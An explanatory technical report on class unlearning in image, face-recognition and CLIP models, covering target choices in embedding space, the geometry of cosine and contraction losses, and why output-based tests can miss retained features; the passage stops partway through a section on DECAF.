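# Machine unlearning by moving a forgotten class to a chosen point in embedding space, and how to test whether it worked

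## What does it mean to make a model forget a class?

Machine unlearning means removing particular data, or what was learned from them, from a trained machine-learning model. Much of the demand comes from privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their data erased. Developers also want to remove data that turned out to be wrong, biased or under copyright. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch is slow and expensive for a large network, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model instead. In class unlearning, the unwanted data make up a whole class, such as every picture of a dog in an image classifier's training set or every photograph of one person in a face-recognition model's.

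An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image into a vector called its embedding or feature. In several of the networks discussed here, this vector has 512 numbers. The head is a single final layer. For each class, it has a weight vector w and a constant b, and it gives an embedding z the score w·z + b. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

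*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on unlearning inside the encoder, sets out the problem in its usual form. The training data are split into a forget set, which contains all examples of the class to be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method starts from the original model and should produce one that behaves like the retrained model, using much less computation. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining can produce many different models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses ten of them as its reference and describes this as a diagnostic standard, not "a universal axiom" for every use of unlearning.

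The most common test checks the model's predictions. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class images that the model still labels correctly, and it should fall to zero. Retain accuracy is the same figure for the other classes, and it should not change. Both are easy to achieve without changing the encoder. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivial method, which is to delete the forgotten class's output from the head. The model can then never give that label, so forget accuracy is exactly zero, but every layer below the head is unchanged. More generally, the paper shows that for any model one can build a second with identical outputs on every input, whose hidden layer also carries all the features of the original network, so no score computed from outputs can tell the two models apart.

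Established unlearning methods get much the same result by training only the head. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) started with a network that correctly labelled about 94% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then applied a method that gives the forget-set images random labels and continues training, but let it change only the head. Forget accuracy fell to 0% and retain accuracy stayed at 93.4%. The encoder had not changed, so a class such as dogs or aeroplanes still formed the same separate group among the embeddings.

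Letting the method change the whole network made little difference. Gao and colleagues froze the resulting encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its embeddings, using labelled images of all ten classes. This classifier, called a linear probe, tests whether a label can still be predicted from the embeddings. It classified 92% of the forgotten class correctly, although the model's own head scored 0%. Kim, Cha and Kim had warned a year earlier, in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), that judging unlearning by output scores can give "a false sense of security".

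### The geometry of embeddings

If a class survives in the embeddings, their arrangement matters. The product w·z equals the lengths of w and z multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so an ordinary head responds to length as well as direction. Many networks, and nearly all modern face-recognition networks, remove the effect of length by dividing each embedding by its length. Every embedding then has length one and lies on the unit hypersphere, the many-dimensional version of the surface of a ball. The natural measure of likeness there is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

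In *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) compared several ways of training such classifiers and found that the discarded length carries a signal of confidence even when the loss ignores it. Ambiguous images tend to produce short vectors. They guess that this happens because an ambiguous image gets pulled toward several classes at once and the pulls partly cancel. So a class can look different before and after its vectors are divided by their length.

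On the sphere, training can work on angles directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, describe a widely used recipe for faces. They scale both the embeddings and the class weight vectors to fixed lengths, so that only cosines count. Let t be the cosine between an image and the weight vector of its true class, and let c run over the cosines with all the other classes. During training the probability assigned to the true class is

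exp(s(t − m)) / [exp(s(t − m)) + Σ exp(s·c)],

where s is a scale (they use 64) and m is the margin (0.35). Training pushes this probability toward 1. The margin is a handicap. Suppose an image has cosine 0.6 with its own class and 0.4 with the only rival. It is already on the correct side. But with the handicap the comparison is 0.25 against 0.4, and after scaling by 64 the probability of the true class comes out below one in ten thousand. The loss is therefore large, and training keeps pulling the image toward its own class and away from the other until the gap in cosines exceeds 0.35 by a comfortable amount. Every class ends up as a compact patch on the sphere, with wide gaps between patches. There are limits to this. In their tests accuracy stopped improving at about m = 0.35, and training failed to converge once m went above 0.45.

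Ordinary classifiers drift toward a similar layout with no margin at all. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens when training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Across seven image datasets and three families of network they found four tendencies, which together they named neural collapse:

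- The embeddings of each class shrink toward their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of them all, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- Each class's weight vector in the head comes to point along its class mean.
- The prediction comes down to picking the nearest class mean.

The layout in the second item is the simplex arrangement, short for simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle around the centre, and with four it is a tetrahedron. The angle between any two class means is the same, and its cosine can be calculated from the number of classes, C. The centred class means, scaled to length one, sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length expands into C terms equal to 1 (the dot product of each vector with itself) and C(C − 1) terms equal to the shared cosine. So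 C + C(C − 1)·cosine = 0, and the cosine is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes this is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and no arrangement of ten directions can separate every pair by a larger angle.

Many encoders end with a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so the cosine between two of their raw class means is never negative. The −1/9 appears only after subtracting the overall average from each class mean.

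Real networks approach this picture but rarely reach it. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of whether language models show the same effect, lists the conditions for it in image classifiers, including equal numbers of examples per class, training well past zero error, and at most one more class than the embedding has dimensions. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the effect begins to appear before training error reaches zero and sharpens from then on.

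Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second unit vector. The squares of that vector's 512 coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/512, and the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The cosine of −1/9 between ten collapsed classes is two and a half standard deviations below zero, a small but real departure from chance. With a hundred classes, the simplex value is −0.01, and a single pair of class means would look no different from a random pair. A face model with 100,000 identities has far too many classes to form a perfect simplex in 512 dimensions, and different people end up close to perpendicular.

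Neural collapse also explains why it is so easy to suppress a class in the head. Gao and colleagues analysed a fully collapsed network whose embeddings stay fixed while a method raises the loss on the forget set. The forgotten class's weight vector rotates until it points directly away from the class mean. Its cosine with the embeddings of the class's images is then −1, the lowest possible value, so the network always predicts another class for them. The embeddings are still clustered where they were, and the main methods in this report try to fix this by training the encoder to move them to a chosen point.

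### Two goals with one name

Whether such a move counts as forgetting depends on the aim. Researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims, which Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) explain for face recognition in *Damnatio Memoriae*.

The older aim is for the model to end up as if it had never seen the forget set, so the retrained model is the standard for success. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort methods by how strongly they guarantee this. An exact method returns the same model that retraining would give (or, where training is random, one drawn from the same distribution). A certified method guarantees a statistical bound on the difference from retraining. A heuristic method has no guarantee, and most methods for deep networks are heuristic.

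The newer aim is to remove an ability, so that the model is no longer useful for recognising the chosen class, whatever a retrained model would do. Öztürk and colleagues call their version adversarial forgetting: two photographs of a chosen person, taken on separate occasions, should no longer match, while everyone else is recognised as before. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) calls its version knowledge deletion and considers a service that gives customers face embeddings. After the service deletes someone at their request, a customer with a few photographs of that person can still train a small classifier on the embeddings to pick them out. Knowledge deletion requires that such a classifier fail to recognise them.

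A model can meet the first aim without meeting the second, because a face recognition model can recognize people it never saw in training. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced angular margins to the field, distinguishes closed-set recognition, where everyone in the test was also in the training data, from open-set recognition, where usually nobody was. Practical systems are mostly open-set, since a border gate or a phone has to handle people the developer never heard of. The system compares two embeddings and declares a match if their cosine exceeds a threshold. It doesn't use the head, which contains the list of training identities. Training gives the model a general ability to tell faces apart, and this ability carries over to strangers. Wang and colleagues removed everyone in their test sets from their training data, and CosFace still reached 99.73% accuracy on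 Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

Öztürk and colleagues measured how much more reliably a face recognition model matches people it was trained on. They trained a CosFace model on 100,000 people and set the threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of different people would pass as a match. The model accepted 100% of true matches for people in the training data and 98.8% for people outside it. The gap was wider on the harder task of finding a person in a gallery with more than 50,000 others, where the rates were 90% and 74% at a similarly strict setting. Retraining without a person would therefore give them some protection in a large search, but almost none against a one-to-one comparison. These figures compare different groups of people, and nobody retrained the model with a single person left out. But one person among 100,000 can hardly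 change the encoder much, so the results for people outside the training data are probably a good guide to what would happen.

In the same experiment, the 1,000 people whom Öztürk and colleagues set out to make unrecognisable were never in the training data. The original model therefore already meets the first aim, because it is the same as a model retrained without them. But it is far from meeting the second, since before any unlearning it matched 91% of pairs of single photographs of these people.

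Faces are an extreme case, since a face encoder is meant to work on people it wasn't trained on, but ordinary image classifiers behave similarly. Cai and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, with some classes left out. A linear probe on the retrained features, given labelled examples of the missing classes, still recognised 75.5% of their test images. The figure was 4.6% for a network with random weights, so the probe was relying on what the retrained network had learned from the other classes. The probe recovered more when the original model was more accurate, so better training makes the retrained model a worse guide to the second aim.

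The two aims can also conflict. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Gao and colleagues, a probe recovered 77% of the left-out class from a retrained model. A method that reduced this figure to zero would satisfy the second aim but fail the first because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model that has lost more than retraining would remove is also detectably different from one that never saw the data.

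## How does training move a forgotten class to a chosen point?

Methods that move a class start from the trained model and continue training it on a sum of two losses:

L = λ_r · L_retain + λ_f · L_forget

The retain loss is low when the model still works well on the retain set, and the forget loss is low when the embeddings of the forget set are close to the target. The coefficients λ_r and λ_f weight the two losses. If the target is a direction a on the unit hypersphere, a natural forget loss is 1 − cos(f, a), where f is the embedding of a forget image. This loss is 0 when the embedding points along the target, 1 when it is perpendicular to the target, and 2 when it points the opposite way.

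Öztürk and colleagues use this loss in one of their methods for making people unrecognisable to a face model. Every forget image has a fixed target of its own. One training step works like this:

1. Draw 64 forget images, balanced across the chosen people, and a batch of retain images.
2. Pass both batches through the encoder and divide each embedding by its length.
3. For each forget image, compute 1 minus the cosine between its embedding and its target, and average the results. For the retain images, compute the CosFace loss described above.
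4. Add the two losses and calculate the gradient, which shows how the total would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights.
5. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Training continues for 40 passes through the data, with the targets fixed. It changes only the network's weights, and the embeddings move as a result. The same weights process everyone else's photographs, so a step that turns one person's embeddings toward a target also shifts other people's embeddings. The retain loss is meant to correct this shift.

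The coefficients alone don't determine how strongly each loss affects training, because the two losses have different scales. Öztürk and colleagues set λ_r and λ_f equal but multiply the forget loss by 100, probably because the CosFace loss multiplies cosines by 64. This makes the CosFace loss up to 64 times as sensitive to a change in a cosine as 1 − cos is.

The retain loss can compare embeddings instead of classifying images. *CURE* (Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this for face recognition without identity labels, where there are no classes to train on. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises any difference between the old and new embeddings of each retain image, in both squared distance and cosine. This is stricter than a classification loss, which lets embeddings move as long as the classes stay apart. Both kinds of loss need retain data, which Le and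 colleagues note are often unavailable because of privacy rules or practical limits. Their method uses only the forget set.

Much of the change probably happens near the end of the network. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient of the ordinary classification loss on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class, layer by layer, in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. About 92% of the gradient's squared size was in the final layers. They did not measure a cosine loss, but the gradient of a loss on the embedding also enters the network at that end. Changing the final layers isn't essential, though, because the model's outputs still showed forgetting when Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the head and trained only the earlier layers.

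### Fixing positions in advance

Choosing a class's position by hand predates its use in unlearning. In *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019) gave every class a fixed direction, called its prototype, then trained a network from scratch to map each image to its class's prototype. The network assigns a new image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding, so it has no classification head to train.

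The prototypes were chosen without looking at any images, with the aim of placing the closest pair as far apart as possible. No general formula gives this layout in three or more dimensions, so the prototypes started from some layout and were repeatedly adjusted to reduce each one's cosine with its nearest neighbour. With 100 dimensions, the resulting network classified 65.0% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 62.1% when each class's prototype lay along its own coordinate axis. With only 25 dimensions for the hundred classes, accuracy was 63.0%.

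So an encoder can learn a layout chosen for it, at least when the directions are well separated. When Mettes and colleagues took the prototypes from word embeddings of the class names, some prototypes were close together (the closest pair had a cosine similarity of 0.74), and accuracy fell to 57.6%.

Unlearning with a target applies the same idea to an already trained network. The class to be forgotten gets a new prototype, and training has to move the embeddings of its images there while keeping the other classes where they are.

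### The pull of the cosine loss

The loss 1 − cos(f, a) does not pull equally hard from every starting point. Let z be the embedding before division by its length, ‖z‖ its length, and φ the angle between z and the target a, which has length one. The cosine is z·a/‖z‖. Differentiating it with respect to z gives

a/‖z‖ − (z·a)z/‖z‖³ = (1/‖z‖) · (a − cos φ · z/‖z‖).

The expression in the last bracket is the target minus its component along z. What remains is the part of the target perpendicular to z, and its length is sin φ. Lowering the loss means raising the cosine, so training pulls the embedding sideways, along the surface of the sphere toward the target, with strength

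sin φ / ‖z‖.

In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) prove this formula for networks that learn without labels by giving similar embeddings to two altered copies of an image. The same mathematics applies to a fixed target.

The pull is strongest when the embedding is at 90 degrees to its target. For an embedding of length 10, the pull is 0.1 at 90 degrees, 0.05 at 30 or 150 degrees, and about 0.017 at 10 or 170 degrees. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random target starts with almost the maximum pull. The pull then fades as the embedding approaches the target. A target close to the class's starting position therefore has little effect, and *PIU* (2026), a method for making an image generator forget a face, avoids such targets because the updates would be near zero.

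The pull also vanishes directly opposite the target, where the loss is at its maximum of 2, because every route around the sphere is equally long. An embedding gets stuck only if it is exactly opposite, and any small deviation lets it start moving, slowly at first. In simulations, *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024), a workshop paper that Draganov and colleagues later expanded, found that large angles slowed training by a factor of about two and long embeddings slowed it by a factor of about a hundred.

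Length strongly affects how far each step turns an embedding, because a longer embedding gets a smaller push and a push of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. Suppose an embedding of length 10 is perpendicular to its target and takes a step with learning rate 10. The step has length 10 × 0.1 = 1 and turns the embedding by 5.7 degrees. If the embedding has length 20, the step has length 0.5 and turns it by 1.4 degrees, about a quarter as far.

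Each step also lengthens the embedding. The step is perpendicular to z, so the new vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle and is longer than the old one. In the example, the length grows from 10 to 10.05. Draganov and colleagues call this a catch-22, since training on cosines needs short embeddings but lengthens them. This explanation assumes that the embedding can move freely. In a network, one set of weights produces all the embeddings, so the movement also depends on what the weights allow and on the retain loss.

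Mettes and colleagues used a slightly different loss, (1 − cos φ)². Squaring multiplies the pull by 2(1 − cos φ), so it becomes

2(1 − cos φ) · sin φ / ‖z‖.

This pull is strongest when an embedding is 120 degrees from the target. Compared with the pull of the plain cosine loss, it is stronger for distant embeddings but fades much faster near the target. At 10 degrees it is about one thirty-third as strong, so embeddings may settle in a looser group around the target.

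### Squared distance and the origin

A cosine loss fixes only the direction of an embedding. To fix its length as well, one can penalise the squared distance to a target point t:

‖z − t‖² = (‖z‖ − ‖t‖)² + 2‖z‖‖t‖(1 − cos φ).

The first term on the right compares the lengths, and the second is the cosine loss multiplied by both lengths. The pull has size 2‖z − t‖ and points straight toward t. It grows with distance and is zero only at the target, so among embeddings of the same length, one pointing directly away from t is pulled hardest. Language-model methods with random targets use this form.

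Dividing every embedding by its length first removes the difference, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is exactly 2(1 − cos φ), twice the cosine loss.

With squared distance, the target can also be the origin. A cosine loss doesn't allow this, because the origin has no direction. The second term is then zero and only ‖z‖² remains, so the loss shortens the embedding without changing its direction. This shrinks the scores of an ordinary classifier, but it would not stop a face-recognition system from recognizing someone, because the system compares directions and even an embedding of length 0.01 has one.

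### One-point contraction

The best-known method that uses the origin is one-point contraction. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, introduced it in July 2025, and in August 2026 they revised the paper under a new title, *One-Point Contraction*. The loss in the first version is

L = average over retain set of cross-entropy(m(x), y) + average over forget set of ‖m(x)‖.

Here m(x) is the vector of scores (logits) that the head gives to image x, one per class, and y is the correct label. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The second term is the length of the score vector. Its gradient with respect to the scores always has size one, however short the vector is, so unlike the cosine loss's gradient, it doesn't shrink as the scores approach the target.

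The first version gives two reasons for choosing the origin. First, a single point and its immediate surroundings have little room to represent differences between images. Second, research on unfamiliar inputs shows that networks tend to give them short embeddings and uncertain predictions. Jung and colleagues found this in retrained models, where images from the missing classes had shorter embeddings and less certain predictions than images from the retained classes. Draganov and colleagues found that networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10 gave shorter embeddings to CIFAR-100 images, and vice versa. The 2026 version adds the practical reason that targeting the origin reduces the whole method to one extra term in an ordinary training loop.

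The main experiment in the first version trained a ResNet-18 to forget three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The forget term had a coefficient of 0.7 and the retain term had a coefficient of 1. After 30 passes through the data, accuracy on the three classes was zero. Accuracy on test images of the other seven was 93.1%, compared with 94.4% before unlearning and 91.7% for a retrained model. One-point contraction took 17 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 59 minutes for retraining, but all 12 of the other unlearning methods tested were faster.

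Jung and colleagues try to remove information about the forget set from the embeddings, not to imitate a retrained model. They call this aim "deep forgetting" in the first version and explicitly rank it above matching a retrained model in the 2026 version. The difference is clearest in an experiment from the first version, where the forget set was a random tenth of the training images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, instead of a whole class. A retrained model still classified 92.9% of the removed images correctly, because it had learned the digits from the remaining images. After one-point contraction, the model classified 7.5% of the removed images correctly, while its accuracy on new test images was 92.6%, about the same as the retrained model's.

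#### How short scores limit confidence

The first version also proves that short score vectors make confident predictions impossible. A classifier turns scores h into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j). Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures the uncertainty of the result. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is 2.30 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

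The theorem gives the lowest entropy possible for a score vector of length at most r. To find it, we can look for the most confident vector of that length. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any shared shift wastes length, and the best vector has scores that sum to zero. The rest of the length should go into raising one score above all the others, which stay equal to each other. (Jung and colleagues prove this step with Lagrange multipliers.) These conditions determine the vector. The top score is r√((C − 1)/C), every other score is −r/√(C(C − 1)), and the gap between them is

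v = r√(C/(C − 1)).

The top probability is therefore at most e^v/(e^v + C − 1), and the entropy is at least

log(e^v + C − 1) − v·e^v/(e^v + C − 1).

For ten classes and r = 1, the top score is 0.949 and the others are −0.105, a gap of 1.054. Since e^1.054 is about 2.87, the top probability is 2.87/11.87, or 0.24, and the other nine classes get 0.084 each. The entropy is 2.22 nats. No score vector of length one or less can give a more confident prediction. The paper's main inequality is simpler but much looser. Its lower bound on the entropy amounts to minus the logarithm of the top probability, which is only 1.42 nats in this case.

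The limit weakens quickly for longer vectors. The same formulas give these values for ten classes:

| Length of score vector | Highest possible top probability | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

So the theorem is useful only if training brings the scores of forget images down to a length of about one or two. It also applies to each image separately, and short scores on the training images do not guarantee short scores on new images of the same class.

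If training only divided every score by a thousand, the probabilities would be almost equal, but the same class would still have the highest score, so forget accuracy wouldn't change. Small scores alone therefore can't explain the zero forget accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The cause is probably the retain loss, which uses images from only seven classes and so lowers the scores of the three missing classes for every image. Once the forget images have scores near zero, even a slight bias of this kind would decide the prediction.

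A short score vector implies a high-entropy prediction, but a long one can also produce maximum entropy. For example, ten scores of 100 each give ten equal probabilities, and that vector has length 316. Taken literally, then, the claim in the 2026 version's abstract that contraction is "equivalent" to driving the prediction to maximum entropy is too strong.

#### Scores are not embeddings

A larger gap in the argument is that the loss acts on the scores, while the aim is to contract the embeddings, and small scores do not guarantee short embeddings. A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 numbers, from which the head computes only ten scores. The embedding can therefore change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any score, so a long and informative embedding can have scores of zero. The first version argues that contracting either should work because the head can stretch an embedding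 only by a limited factor, but this shows only that short embeddings produce small scores (apart from the head's constants).

A network can greatly reduce the one-point contraction loss without moving any embeddings. Jung and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and calculated a new head by least squares, with target scores of zero for forget images and the usual scores for the rest. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes fell to 0.4%, and accuracy on test images of the other classes was 95.3%. The full method also trains the encoder, so the embeddings may still contract. A later section describes the linear-map test that Jung and colleagues use to check whether they do.

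### Relabelling and shadow classes

Older unlearning methods assign new labels to the forget images without specifying where the embeddings should move. Their losses are still lowest at particular places in embedding space, so in effect these methods also have targets.

In random relabelling, as Habbati and colleagues define it, each forget image gets a wrong label chosen uniformly at random. Averaged over many draws, the loss is lowest when the model gives the true class no probability and each of the other C − 1 classes an equal share. If the head stays fixed and its weight vectors form a simplex arrangement, the best direction for the embedding is directly away from the weight vector of its true class. Its cosine with that vector is then −1, and its cosine with each of the others is 1/(C − 1), so all the wrong classes tie. The loss keeps falling as the embedding grows longer, so the implicit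 target is a direction with no fixed length.

This target moves if the random label may also be the true one. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses this case for two classes. Half the draws push the score up and half push it down, and the two balance when the score is zero. With more classes, the pushes balance when every class has equal probability. Under the same fixed head, the embedding that produces equal probabilities is the origin, which is also the target of one-point contraction.

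These calculations assume that each image gets a new random label at every step. If each image instead keeps its first wrong label, a large network can memorise the labels, and the images may end up scattered among the other classes.

They also assume a fixed head, but in practice the head is trained too. Training can then lower a relabelling loss by turning the class's weight vector away from the embeddings without moving them, as Gao and colleagues showed for methods that raise the classification loss on the forget set. The loss depends only on the angle between the weight vector and the embedding, so turning either one can lower it. A cosine loss toward a chosen target prevents this because it doesn't depend on the head, so only changes to the encoder can lower it. The one-point contraction loss prevents it only partly, because the head affects the scores.

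*Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds a temporary output to the head, a "shadow" class, and trains the model to assign every forget image to it. It then deletes that output, and each forget image goes to whichever remaining class has the highest score. Training implicitly moves the forget images toward the direction of the shadow class's weight vector, which no one chooses in advance and which changes during training. Since the loss pulls all the forget images toward the same direction and does nothing to separate them, they may well still form a group after the output is deleted.

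Chen and colleagues train on the forget set alone. They argue that the other classes should change little because no forget image receives one of their labels. When Jung and colleagues ran the method in the three-class CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to almost zero, but accuracy on test images of the other seven classes also dropped, from 94.4% to 85.2%. Random relabelling with a retain loss kept that accuracy at 93.5%. Jung and colleagues developed a rival method and chose the training settings for this comparison, but a drop like this is to be expected when no retain loss corrects the shared weights.

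## Where should the target be, and should all examples share it?

A developer who moves a forgotten class must choose where to send it and whether to send all its images to the same place. Researchers have sent classes to the origin (one-point contraction), to another person's embedding, to the edge of a curved space, and to the point directly opposite where the class started. Some have given each image its own target, for thousands in total, and others use no target and push the images of a class apart. Most papers test only their own choice, sometimes with small variations. Öztürk and colleagues compare several choices on the same faces, so their study is the main evidence below.

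### Another person's place

*PIU* makes a face generator called Arc2Face forget one person. Arc2Face takes an embedding from a face-recognition model and draws new pictures of the person it belongs to. After unlearning, the forgotten person's embedding should produce pictures of someone else. To choose the replacement, the method averages each person's embeddings in a set of celebrity photographs. It then picks at random from the people whose averages have a cosine similarity of 0.19 to 0.21 with the forgotten person's average.

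The cosine of 0.2 between the target and the forgotten person is a compromise. A target too close to the person gives almost no gradient, as the last section explained, while one on the far side of the sphere might lead the generator through regions that contain no faces, so that its pictures stop looking real. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, which makes the target a fairly close lookalike by the recognition model's standards, because unrelated faces are nearly perpendicular. When the nearest neighbour of a celebrity photograph showed a different person, the cosine was typically about 0.25, compared with about 0.8 when it showed the same person.

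The evidence for choosing 0.2 is thin. In a test with 20 forgotten people, the more distant target at 0.1 removed more of the person, with an average cosine of 0.29 between the new pictures and the original person, compared with 0.39 for the target at 0.2. Retained people stayed about equally recognisable (0.712 and 0.713). The argument for 0.2 is that it changed the overall appearance of retained people's pictures less, but that measure varied irregularly across the five values tested. None of the five was below 0.1, so we can conclude little from this test about perpendicular or opposite targets.

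Moving to the target was also not enough. When training only taught the generator to treat the forgotten person as the target person, the pictures kept a cosine of 0.56 with the original. The method therefore aims past the target. Arc2Face draws by repeatedly predicting the noise in an image and removing it, and the prediction that training aims for is

ε(target) − η · [ε(forgotten) − ε(target)],

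where ε(·) is the original model's prediction for each person. With η = 1, the aim is as far beyond the target as the target is from the starting point, and the cosine with the original person fell to 0.34.

The concern about unrealistic faces applies to generators. A recognition model doesn't generate images, so its targets don't need to lie near real faces.

### Other classes, at the edge of hyperbolic space

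*DIET* (Kunananthaseelan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the remaining classes as targets. It works with CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders were trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a beagle". To make CLIP forget one breed of dog, *DIET* moves the embeddings of that breed's pictures toward those of the sentences for other breeds. The targets come from the text encoder, so the method needs no retain images.

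The targets sit at the edge of hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow much faster than in ordinary space. One way to draw it is as the inside of a ball of radius one. A point drawn at radius r has a true distance from the centre of log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). That is 2.9 at r = 0.9, 5.3 at r = 0.99, and infinite at the boundary. Because every point inside is infinitely far from a target on the boundary, distance can't serve as a loss. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues use the Busemann function instead, which measures progress toward a boundary point p:

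δ(z) = log( ‖p − z‖² / (1 − ‖z‖²) ).

It is 0 at the centre of the ball. At radius 0.9, it is −2.9 in the direction of p, 2.3 at right angles to that direction, and 2.9 on the opposite side. So the loss keeps falling as an embedding approaches its own target, and rises if it approaches the boundary somewhere else.

The infinite distance of the targets probably matters less than Kunananthaseelan and colleagues suggest. They hypothesise that embeddings pushed toward infinity lose their influence on the model. But CLIP compares only directions, and mapping an embedding into the ball leaves its direction unchanged, so pushing it straight outward would not alter any prediction. Their experiments also support this, because random boundary points worked much worse than the text-based targets despite being just as far away. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the model still recognised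 52% of the forgotten images with random targets and 16% with text-based ones. On a dataset of flowers, the figures were 28% and 6%. Accuracy on the test images hardly differed.

Each image gets its own assignment to one of these targets through optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost. The cost here is the Busemann function. Each target normally has to receive a fixed share of the images, which stops them all from going to the same one. The paper describes the assigned classes as semantically distant, but minimising this cost favours targets that are already close. That may be an advantage, because retrained models also tend to merge a missing class into a similar retained one, according to *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025). When Kunananthaseelan and colleagues assigned the flower images to targets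 at random, accuracy on the test images fell from 61% to 52%.

Using 16 images per class, the full method reduced average accuracy across four datasets from 79% to 8% on the forgotten class and from 78% to 69% on the test images. But the embeddings moved only a little. For one breed, the Shiba Inu, the average cosine similarity between the pictures and their caption fell by about 0.1. The paper lists this as a limitation because the method weakens the link between image and text without removing it.

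### What happens when images share a target

If all the forgotten images have the same target, successful training makes their embeddings more alike. Suppose every embedding has unit length and a cosine of c with the shared target. Each embedding then consists of a common part of length c, pointing along the target, and a remainder at right angles to it. If the remainders are unrelated, the cosine between any two embeddings is about c², or 0.81 when c = 0.9.

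In face recognition, sending all of a forgotten person's photographs to one target would defeat the purpose, because it would make that person easier to match. In the original model of Öztürk and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between two photographs is close to zero for different people and about 0.48 higher for the same person. If several forgotten people shared the target, they would also match one another, and anyone who saw an embedding near it could tell that the person had been forgotten.

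The same thing can happen when images share a point to move away from. Öztürk and colleagues tested NegGrad+, an older method they adapted by giving each forgotten person an extra class in the head and training the model to get that class wrong. This pushes all of a person's images away from the same weight vector, and they ended up closer together than before. The gap between same-person and stranger scores rose from 0.480 to 0.968, so two photographs of a person used in the unlearning had almost the same embedding. At a strict threshold, the share of pairs that matched rose from 91.2% to 99.8%.

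Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, deliberately push embeddings toward the opposite side of the sphere. They want an image generator to forget an object in certain styles, such as people painted like Van Gogh, but still draw it in others. They calculate the object's average direction μ from the styles they want to keep, then add each forgotten embedding's cosine with μ to the loss. The loss is lowest when every forgotten embedding is at −μ, so they all share that target. After 1,000 training steps, the forgotten combinations formed a distinct cluster in a plot, which Xiao and colleagues took as a sign that the model had eliminated the influence of those combinations.

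They also report that the forgotten embeddings dispersed, citing an estimate of their concentration around μ that fell from 1,773 to 0. By their formula, 1,773 corresponds to an average cosine with μ of about 0.70, but any negative average gives 0. Embeddings packed tightly around −μ would therefore get the same estimate as embeddings scattered evenly over the sphere, so the drop to 0 doesn't show that the embeddings dispersed, and the plot suggests they regrouped.

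A related problem arises in face generators with GUIDE, an earlier method that redirects forgotten people toward the average face. Its targets lie somewhat beyond the average, so they differ a little from person to person. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SUGAR* that an observer can still detect the association between a forgotten person and the average face. They also show that GUIDE makes the faces of retained people start to look like the average one. Their alternative trains a small network to choose a separate replacement for each person, with broadly similar features but a recognisably different identity. They use it to remove up to 200 people.

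One replacement per person is enough for a generator, where the goal is to stop it generating the original face. In a recognition model, the targets have to differ from image to image, because with a single target all of that person's photographs would still map to the same place and match each other.

Ordinary classifiers can also regroup a class when nobody has chosen a target. Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, point out that training a model only to avoid the correct label can send most of the forgotten images to one or two other classes, where they form a new cluster. To prevent this they minimise

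(average probability of the true class) − λ · (entropy of the average prediction).

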